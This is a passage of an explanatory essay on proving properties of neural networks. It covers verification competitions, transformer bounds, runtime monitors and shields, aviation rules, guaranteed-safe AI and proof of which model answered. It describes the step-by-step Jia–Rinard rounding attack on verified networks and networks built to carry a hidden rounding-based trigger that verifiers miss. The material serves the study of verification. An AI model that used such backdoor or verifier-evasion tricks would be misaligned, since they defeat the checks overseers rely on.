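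Adding noise makes the classifier's output change gradually as its input changes, so a test at one input gives information about nearby inputs, much as a load test on a beam gives information about similar loads. In principle, a large network is no harder to certify this way than a small one. In 2019 this was the only certification method that anyone had made work on full-size images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. One smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the images correctly and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49%. The highest share certified at a radius of 3 was 12%.

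The guarantee is weaker than a proof because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so people estimate it from samples. If 688 noisy copies of the picture all get the label "cat", p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, because a smaller p would produce such a run less than once in a thousand attempts. More samples can make the chance of a wrong certificate arbitrarily small, but not zero.

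The guarantee also covers only the new, smoothed classifier. The original network may mislabel a picture right next to the certified one, since a tiny region of mistakes hardly affects the average over the noise. Using the smoothed classifier requires running the original network many times for every picture, usually with some loss of accuracy.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared exact verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In each task, a tool must prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit, often about 100 seconds. The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 sets of tasks in the main track, while the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 sets.

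α,β-CROWN won, with answers to 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. That figure flatters the field a little, because 1,080 of the tasks involve tiny networks that classify sentences. Without them, the share is 91%. These are some of its results:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
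| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, a picture classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification of the ACAS Xu drone networks has become much faster. Three tools solved all 186 tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45, which had often taken Reluplex hours. Faster hardware explains part of the speedup, but better bounds matter more because the number of cases can double with every unit.

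The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its tasks allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. The percentages also don't show how often a tool would succeed on an ordinary picture. The organisers of several sets removed the easy tasks beforehand, and Ladner and colleagues list the α,β-CROWN team as a proposer of at least seven of the 24 sets. A deliberately simple tool that used linear bounds and a search for counterexamples, without splitting, still solved 46% of the tasks.

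Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for incorrect answers or for counterexamples that were missing or invalid:

| Tool | Penalties |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Most of Agate's total comes from a late bug that spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out, not from false proofs. SobolBox, however, is unsound by design. It samples inputs and reports a property as proved if the outputs it finds stay well inside the limit.

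The organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such check for a claimed proof, and normally catch a false one only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some sets of tasks therefore have answers that the organisers know in advance. One set uses networks built from logical formulas, much as in the NP-completeness proof, and SuperSimple got 14 of those 100 tasks wrong. Another set hides counterexamples where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. On this set, α,β-CROWN received its only penalty and NeuralSAT received eight.

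A verifier of this kind is a large program full of optimisations, and it lacks the small kernel that checks proofs in a proof assistant. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, it makes sense to run two unrelated verifiers on anything important. Such tools have become easy to build. Vibecheck's developers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it in two months, and it came second with 3,108 answers and no penalties.

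### Transformers

According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), researchers have done little work on verifying transformers, the type of network used in language models. The difficulty comes from *attention*, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word affects the others. An attention head calculates a score for each pair of words by multiplying a list of numbers for one word (the query) by a list for the other (the key). It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average.

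In a ReLU network, one factor in every product is a fixed weight. In attention, both factors depend on the input, and bounds on such products are loose. For example, if both factors are the same number u, between −1 and 1, their product u² is never negative, but bounds that treat the factors separately allow it to be −1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) similarly says that existing linear bounds on these products may be too loose for real-world models.

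*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the products make the problem hard. If the query can vary, finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard with as few as two words. If the query is fixed, a computer can find the worst case efficiently, even though the step that turns scores into weights remains. Ataei also developed bounds that take the products into account. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, they were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN, the method on which α,β-CROWN builds. But these bounds cover one head at a time, and a proof about the whole model would have to combine all 144 heads with everything between them.

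The competition's transformers are much smaller and classify pictures. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, for changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. ACT reported proofs of all 200, but there is good reason to doubt them. The organisers of this set had removed every task for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. In another set of 72 tasks, eight properties were false. ACT found a valid counterexample to only one and received penalties for the other seven.

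In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to verify the output of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, under small changes to the lists of numbers that represent the words. They obtained proofs for the first layer, and these revealed a difference that ordinary inspection had missed. Earlier researchers had found two attention heads that both seemed to detect repeated names. Under tiny changes, one provably kept its attention on the same word in all 60 test sentences, but the method could prove this for the other in only one sentence.

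For deeper layers and for the whole model, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation and needs a limit on the error. Zhang and colleagues estimate that error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call all their results sound, but samples can miss the worst case, so these results are strong tests, not proofs. A search of 450 combinations of inputs and sizes of change found no counterexample. They also have a formula for a guaranteed limit, but that limit is much looser.

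The changes they allow are also very small, mostly reaching only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different word. The region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, and a certificate for it does not guarantee anything about how the model behaves if a user changes a single word.

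## What proofs about networks leave open

The drone networks in the previous section take five numbers as input, and a few inequalities on those numbers exactly define "another aircraft is directly ahead". Nobody knows a formula over pixels that defines "a pedestrian is directly ahead", or one over text that defines "harmful". Anyone who had such a formula could program it directly instead of training a network. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) raised this problem for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects, and thought that a specification might be impossible to write for some tasks.

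### What a proof about one picture covers

People usually prove local robustness instead, around photographs that someone has labelled "pedestrian". A photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high, like those in CIFAR-10, consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. If each number may change by up to 2, it has at most five possible values, so the proof covers up to 5³⁰⁷² of the 256³⁰⁷² possible pictures of this size, or about one in 10⁵²⁵¹. Proofs around 10,000 different photographs would raise that to about one in 10⁵²⁴⁷.

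These fractions make the coverage look worse than it is, because nearly all the other pictures are meaningless noise. A fairer comparison is with what the same camera might record a moment later. If the sun comes out and every number rises by 3, the new picture is outside the region. If the pedestrian moves one pixel to the left, the numbers along the edge of a dark coat against a light wall may change by 100.

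Some proofs cover changes that a real camera would see. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports tests of networks from the verification competition against camera movements. CIFAR-10 networks were provably robust in 69% of cases when the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, 10% when it tilted up or down by the same angle, and 7% when it turned to the side. For traffic signs, the figure was zero for every movement, with 178 timeouts. The competition's own camera tasks are much easier. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre.

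A second network can also define the images. In one set of competition tasks, a generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier has to prove that another network closely estimates the distance from the image. The five numbers describe a varied set of images, but the proof covers only images the generator can draw, and nobody has proved that those look like real roads.

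For text, the competition uses sentences from two collections, one about whether a chatbot admits to being a machine and one about medical questions. The proposers made variants of each sentence by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another model turned every variant into 30 numbers, and the proposers drew the smallest box that contained them all. The property to verify is that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A rephrasing that nobody generated may lie outside the box. Many points inside it match no sentence, so some of the counterexamples that tools find may be harmless.

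Sometimes a network's output should change when its input changes slightly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that replacing one word with a synonym from a dictionary changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Some of those changes are surely faults, but others may be right, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, and a formula can't determine which changes are right.

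### Properties that people can state

Some useful properties don't depend on labelled examples. Databases, for instance, can use a network to estimate how many rows a query will return. Widening a query can't reduce the number of rows, so the estimate should be *monotonic*: if a ≤ b, then f(a) ≤ f(b). This property relates two runs of the same network, which the competition's specification language couldn't express until a new version was released in 2026.

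Other properties come from physics. One network in the competition predicts how a power grid should meet demand. Power flowing into each junction must equal power flowing out, and no line, generator or voltage may exceed its limits. The verifier must prove that the worst violation of these constraints stays within a tolerance. Output formats are also easy to specify, since a short grammar can define a valid date, for example.

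Networks with few inputs also avoid the coverage problem. One set of tasks uses control systems described by two to six numbers and requires a proof that covers every state within fixed limits. So the missing specification is mainly a problem for perception and language, where people also have the most reason to use networks.

### Rounding, order and hardware

A verifier usually reasons about the network as a mathematical formula, but a computer rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can't store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Calculated from left to right,

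2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1.

In the 64-bit format, both give 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors and programs may add them in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different answers on different machines.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can break a proof. They attacked small image networks that a verifier called MIPVerify had reported as robust:

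1. They darkened a photograph until the verifier only just reported it as robust. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would have changed the verdict.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong label.
3. They nudged the pixels of that picture at random by up to 0.0000002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept the nudges that helped, until the label changed.

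They tried this on 64 photographs with five ways of doing the calculation, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fifth way, which is faster but rounds less accurately, broke 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 proofs. The darkened photographs were chosen to be borderline, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test photographs.

One way to allow for rounding errors is to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.1 but claim it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough, and someone who designs the network can magnify its rounding errors. For a network that nobody has tampered with, a margin seems more reasonable than they allow. Their attack always worked when the closest wrong label scored less than about a millionth below the correct one, and never when the gap was more than about 0.0003. But *Floating-Point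 Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many existing proofs.

Tampering makes the gap far worse. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a unit in a digit-recognition network that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The network works normally when the result is 1, but 32-bit rounding makes the result 0, which causes the network to give wrong labels. It labelled 98.11% of test pictures correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. A 64-bit verifier therefore examines what is in effect a different network from the one a 32-bit device runs.

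They built other networks that respond to the order of addition. On one graphics processor, such a network was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten pictures at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them singly. They then tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups:

| Hidden trigger | Did it work in practice? | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | yes | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | yes | 0 of 10 |
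| Order, harder | yes, in one of eight environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | no | 10 of 10 |

The proof has to cover the calculation that the device performs, which isn't exact, so a verifier that used exact arithmetic would not solve this problem. Szász and colleagues point out that simple interval bounds cover a device's results if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the device. That is realistic for a flight computer that always runs the same compiled program. Engineers can also verify the C code of such a program, which turns the task into ordinary software verification, or use networks that calculate only with whole numbers.

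Exact repeatability is much harder to achieve for a large language model that runs on many processors and handles a varying number of requests at once. According to *TAO* (2025), developers can make calculations exactly repeatable across graphics processors, but this slows them considerably and takes a lot of engineering work. Even the organisers of the verification competition had to settle on one version of the software for checking counterexamples in 2026. If the output in that check misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

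### How far proofs are from current language models

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16, the largest network with proofs in the 2026 competition. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models.

Proofs about parts of language models go somewhat further. Researchers often interpret a layer by training a simpler network to imitate it and studying the imitation. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how much a layer and its imitation can differ when synonyms replace words in the input, mostly for GPT-2 but also for models with one to two billion parameters. Each proof covers one layer, and they had to build the region of inputs to that layer from examples because verifiers can't yet carry a region through a whole model.

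The number of layers matters as much as the number of parameters. If each layer makes the bounds 1.5 times as wide as they need to be, they are 130 times too wide after 12 layers, as in GPT-2 small, and 37 billion times too wide after 60. Splitting into cases can tighten the bounds, but a large model has far too many units to split.

Ladner and Althoff propose to avoid this by working block by block. An engineer chooses a box of permitted input values for each block and proves that every output of one block lies within the next block's box. The looseness then can't accumulate, just as an inductive invariant lets someone check a program one step at a time. They haven't completed such a proof. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the box they could handle was about five times too small. Retraining could help, since training an imitation with verification in mind cut the proved difference by about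 90%. Even if someone completes the chain for a large model, they will still have to specify a property worth proving.

### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average, and the researchers aimed to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy.

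There are only 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. But every extra number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64. To find a shorter proof, researchers studied the weights and found that the models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy whatever they attend to. For the input 12, 20, 31, 7, the 31 gets about 800,000 times as much attention as the 20, so the model outputs 31. Near-ties are harder, since for 30, 30, 31, 30, the 31 gets only 53% of the attention.

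Because attention takes an average, they could prove that simple inputs settle the complicated ones. If a model is right on inputs such as 12, 12, 31, 7 and 20, 20, 31, 7, it is also right on 12, 20, 31, 7. The simple inputs contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, so the number of cases grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. A still shorter proof treats many small numbers alike and considers only two numbers at a time:

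| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |

Further approximations lowered the proved accuracy to 28%, and some versions proved almost nothing. The shorter proofs lose so much because the explanation is not quite complete: the weights also contain small leftovers with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. If 100 leftovers each shift a result by 0.01 in a random direction, the total is typically about 0.1, but the proof must allow for 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances multiply until the proof guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about the typical case.

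Testing these models on a million random inputs gives a better estimate of their accuracy than the 95.3% figure. The proofs are more valuable as a test of understanding, because a wrong or vague explanation of the network gives a weak bound.

Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values into features across several layers. The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer but not for a whole model, even though the main experiments used a model with only 33 million parameters.

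In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) made a proof possible by altering a model the size of GPT-2, removing steps that are hard to analyse and replacing some attention heads with short programs. A small circuit in the altered model chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The proof shows that it chooses correctly for 1,280 fixed prompts, even if the values entering the last step change slightly. Running the model on those prompts would establish most of this without a proof. Somani also found a counterexample outside those prompts. For a similar task with brackets, the circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads, so there was no small part to verify.

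### Retraining and new inputs

A proof about fixed weights no longer applies when the weights change. The earlier example, ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), never exceeds 1.5 for inputs between 0 and 1. If retraining changes the first weight from 1 to 1.6, the output at x = 1 and y = 0 is 1.6.

For small networks this is only a minor inconvenience. Engineers can rerun the automatic verifiers after each change, which takes seconds or minutes for the drone networks. The general argument in the compact proofs also holds for any weights in a model of the same design, so only the calculation has to be repeated. Gross and colleagues did this for all 151 models, and for 604 others that read lists of different lengths. But if the new network fails verification, its developers have to train it again or do without the guarantee. A system that learns continuously may also change before the verifier finishes.

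A proof can also cover a range of weights. In the example, the output stays at or below 1.5 for every value of the first weight up to 1.5, so a proof of that statement still holds after retraining if the first weight stays within this limit and the other weights don't change. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies the idea to GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable numbers added for fine-tuning. All 50 changes sampled from the calculated range were safe, but only in the sense that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its original value. The range also depends on an estimate of how fast the model's behaviour changes with its weights, so the result is strong evidence but not a proof.

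A proof may not cover new inputs, even if the network hasn't changed. For example, a proof about inputs near 10,000 test photographs doesn't cover the next photograph the camera takes. These tools are too slow to verify each new picture as it arrives. A verifier may spend 100 seconds on one picture, and in that time a camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 3,000. The drone networks don't have this problem if the proof covers every situation in which they will operate. A simple check of five numbers shows whether the aircraft is in one of those situations.

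### Five challenges from 2016

Seshia and colleagues listed five challenges for verifying systems that learn. Progress since then has been uneven:

| Challenge | The difficulty they described | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | nobody may be able to list everything that matters to a car in rush-hour traffic | generators can describe a few kinds of scene, but not open traffic |
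| Writing specifications | it is unclear what a specification for recognising objects would look like | a standard language for properties of networks, but no definition of "pedestrian" |
| Modelling systems that learn | networks are complicated and may keep changing | good methods for small fixed networks, and only early work on changing ones |
| Verification tools | existing tools were too slow and mostly gave yes-or-no answers | the most progress, with proofs about networks that have millions of parameters |
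| Designing systems to be correct from the start | no established way to train a network to meet a specification | certified training, at a cost in accuracy |

The tools improved fastest partly because researchers could measure progress on fixed sets of tasks, but they have no such test for whether a specification captures what people mean by "pedestrian".

Seshia and colleagues recommended avoiding that question where possible by specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the network. For example, a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. That requirement is easy to state without a formula over pixels, but someone then has to prove that the car meets it even though its network will sometimes be wrong.

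## Proving the system around a learned component

A car can keep its distance even if its network is sometimes wrong, provided that a simpler program can always take over in time. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design of this kind, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 1990s. It let engineers try out new control software on a running machine without putting the machine at risk. With a network as the new software, the design has these parts:

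- The *learned controller* drives the car. Nobody proves anything about it.
- The *fallback controller* does one simple thing, such as braking hard in a straight line.
- The *monitor* checks many times a second whether the fallback could still keep the car safe if it had to wait until the next check. If not, the monitor switches to the fallback at once.

The proof needs one invariant: the fallback can still stop the car in time. A parked car satisfies it. The switching rule preserves it while the network drives, and the laws of motion preserve it while the fallback brakes. The only fact the proof uses about the network's commands is how hard they can make the car accelerate, so the network's size doesn't matter.

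### When the fallback has to take over

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and half a second passes between the monitor's signal and the moment the brakes act. If the car holds its speed during that delay, it needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

to stop. The monitor must therefore act before the gap is any smaller. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so it has to act at 45.3 metres.

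A faulty network might also make the car accelerate. At 2 m/s² for the full 0.6 seconds, the car would reach 21.2 m/s and need 49.8 metres to stop. A monitor that switches 49.8 metres from the obstacle is safe with any network, even one that accelerates straight towards the obstacle. The hybrid-system proof is much like the one for the train and the red signal.

A larger threshold also causes more needless braking. A monitor that never let the car move would satisfy the safety property, so engineers also have to measure how often the fallback takes over when nothing is wrong.

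### Blocking single actions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues proposed putting a *shield* between such a program and the world. The shield blocks unsafe actions and lets the program choose among the rest.

Suppose a toy car moves along a row of squares towards a wall. At each step it keeps its speed or changes it by 1, then moves forward by that many squares. A tool can find the hopeless states by working backwards from the crash:

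1. At speed 2 with no free squares left, the car has to move at least one square, so it hits the wall.
2. At speed 3 with two free squares left, the best it can do is slow to 2 and use up both squares. That leads to the hopeless state in step 1, so this state is hopeless too.
3. The tool repeats this until it finds no more such states. In the end, a car at speed v turns out to need at least v(v − 1)/2 free squares.

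At speed 3 with five free squares, the shield only allows the car to slow down. Keeping the same speed would leave two free squares, and the car needs three to stop. The shield can also run during training, so the program never hits the wall while it experiments. But the tool has to search every state of the model, which limits the method to small or coarse models.

### What the braking proof assumes

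Each number in the calculation is an environment assumption, and the proof is worth little if one of them is wrong:

| Assumption | How it might fail | Gap needed instead of 43.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes achieve 6 m/s² | a wet road allows only 4 m/s² | 60 m |
| The brakes act within 0.5 seconds | a busy computer delays the signal, and it takes 1 second | 53.3 m |
| The distance reading is correct | the sensor reads 5% too far | a reading of 45.5 m |
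| The obstacle stands still | it moves towards the car at 10 m/s | 81.7 m |

On the wet road, a car whose fallback takes over at 43.3 metres hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s, more than half its original speed. Engineers can add a safety margin by assuming the worst plausible value for each number.

They also have to find a safe fallback. Stopping suddenly may be the wrong choice on a motorway, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. The standards body ASTM has an aviation standard for this design, F3269, which is meant for functions that nobody has been able to certify. Its examples include an autopilot based on machine learning and a system that takes over to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground.

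### If a network measures the distance

In many cars, the distance comes from a network that interprets camera images. If the obstacle is 40 metres away and the network outputs 100, the monitor compares 100 with 49.8 and does nothing. The monitor is correct and the proof is valid, but the premise that the network's distance is accurate is false, as a premise was at Warsaw. Nobody can prove this premise, because no formula defines "obstacle" in terms of pixels.

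A consistency check catches some of these errors. At 20 m/s, the distance to a stationary obstacle should shrink by 2 metres every 0.1 seconds, so a jump from 40 to 100 metres is suspicious. The check cannot catch an obstacle that the network never detects, because there are no readings to compare.

It is better to give the monitor its own sensor. A radar or laser measures distance from the time an echo takes, without training, though a program still has to decide which echoes are obstacles and which are road signs. The car then crashes only if both sensors fail together. Fog or heavy rain can affect both, so simply multiplying their failure rates doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often that happens.

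This leaves a proof that the car stops *if* the distance is right to within some margin, plus a statistical estimate of how often it is. RATP handled the platform doors on line 13 this way. Splitting the problem helps because testers can concentrate on one question about the network instead of everything the car might do. But the final guarantee is a probability, and it can't be stronger than the evidence about the sensors.

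### Aviation rules in 2026

The software rules for aircraft don't fit neural networks well. DO-178C, for instance, requires measuring how much of the code the tests run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the units of a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Nobody can trace an individual weight back to a requirement, either.

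In Europe, the AI Act leaves most of the detail for civil aviation to aviation law, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The aviation regulator EASA is therefore writing its own rules. EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | assists a person |
| 2 | acts automatically under a person's oversight |
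| 3 | acts with little or no human intervention at the time |

EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. Another proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 has so far appeared only in a draft guidance paper from June 2026, which also discusses reinforcement learning.

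For now, EASA considers only networks that finish training before they are used in flight, and none at levels A or B of DO-178C, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that being part of a larger system does not in itself relax the requirements on a network. So a developer can't just add a monitor and expect the regulator to ignore the network.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, works case by case. Its trial project with Collins Aerospace concerned a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides which altitude to fly, so a failure would have only minor effects (level D).

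Both regulators take part in the committee that is writing a common standard, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. The committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. It also lists a report on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027. The standard's first edition will cover only levels C and D.

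The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the trained network. The agency wants measurements of the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. For small networks, a verifier can prove limits on that change in output.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee to much more powerful systems. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should run powerful AI only on hardware and software that carry proofs of safety, and let AI find the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three components:

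- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. (In Jackson's terms, this is a requirement.)
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system's actions satisfy the safety specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that they don't.

For the braking car, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking and delay, and the safety specification is "never hit the obstacle". The scheme is a satisfaction argument in which the world model supplies the environment assumptions. The scale is new, since Dalrymple and colleagues hope to do this for systems such as power grids, with AI doing much of the modelling and proving.

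ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, has backed the idea with a programme called Safeguarded AI. According to Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

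Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025, ARIA stopped an £18 million phase for training specialised AI and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, then the director, said the phase would more likely than not have ended with no team selected, because general models were expected to gain the same abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). Ammann, who has since become director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely.

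ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million. ARIA has dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

The thesis keeps the design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup as one goal for physical systems. It also proposes using AI to search for *certificates*, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. In the train example, d − v²/2 was a certificate because a few lines of algebra show that it never drops below zero. When a system is too complicated for such a formula, researchers can train a second network to serve as the certificate and then verify that network.

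### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that guarantees of this kind won't extend to the physical world. The objections are roughly these:

- *There is no adequate model.* Physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like a complete set of formal rules from which a prover could work.
- *Nobody can specify harm.* A rule against hitting an obstacle is easy to write down. A rule against making any molecule that would hurt people is not.
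- *There is too little data on the starting conditions.* Even with perfect rules, a prover needs to know the present state of the world accurately. If small errors double every two days, roughly as in weather forecasting, measurements ten times as precise extend a forecast by less than a week.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that one such proposal in biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes verified software, but not as a replacement for other work on AI safety, partly because developers who built only verified tools would lose out to those who build general AI.

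Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. This is a good answer to objections based on Turing's halting theorem, but it is less convincing about biology, since nobody designed the human body to be verifiable. Another commenter, who favours software that carries its own proofs, still called the proposals Dickson criticises wildly unrealistic.

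A model also doesn't have to be complete. The braking proof needs only a lower limit on how fast the car slows down, not a theory of rubber and asphalt. Ammann's thesis calls for models that can express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and for monitors that raise an alarm when observations don't fit the model. This answers much of Dickson's argument when a simple, cautious limit is enough to prevent the harm, but nobody has found such a limit for molecules or persuasive text.

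Some of this dispute is empirical. In reply, Omohundro anticipated AI that could prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has since gone well beyond that. Engineers can test whether a model of a power grid is accurate enough by comparing its predictions with measurements. The claim that verified systems can't compete is also empirical. Observation can't settle what counts as harm, although it can show what a given rule would allow. Better theorem proving doesn't make a false world model true, so the progress since 2024 answers only part of the objection. ARIA's move towards software is consistent with this limit, since the "world" there is mostly a processor whose behaviour people can specify in a manual and test.

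### Proving which model answered

A proof or test of a model helps customers only if that model answers their questions, but a provider could switch to a cheaper one, or an attacker could alter the replies. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model produced a reply. It does not prove anything about how the model behaves, including whether its answers are true or safe.

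The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. For each reply, it produces a short cryptographic proof that a model with this fingerprint gives this reply to this question. Customers can check the proof without seeing the weights. Unlike a proof in Lean, this proof is convincing only as long as nobody can break the cryptography.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) give these figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta:

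| | |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token |
| Speed of proving, on one H100 graphics processor | about 110 tokens (pieces of text) per second |
| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | about 19 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Preparation | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
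| Graphics processor time, compared with ordinary use | about 70 to 95 times as much |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At FlashProve's speed, that would take about nine seconds. The model has about 2,900 times as many parameters as VGG16, the largest network in the verification competition. FlashProve can handle a model this large because it only has to show that one calculation happened as claimed, whereas a robustness proof has to cover every input in a region.

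FlashProve is still far from everyday use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only with models that activate only part of their network for each token, and requires whole-number arithmetic with no random choices. Whole-number arithmetic avoids rounding differences between machines, but most providers don't run their models that way. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's preferred tokens, and none matched throughout. Customers also have to get the fingerprint from someone they trust, such as the evaluator who tested the model, because a fingerprint supplied only by the provider could belong to the cheaper model.

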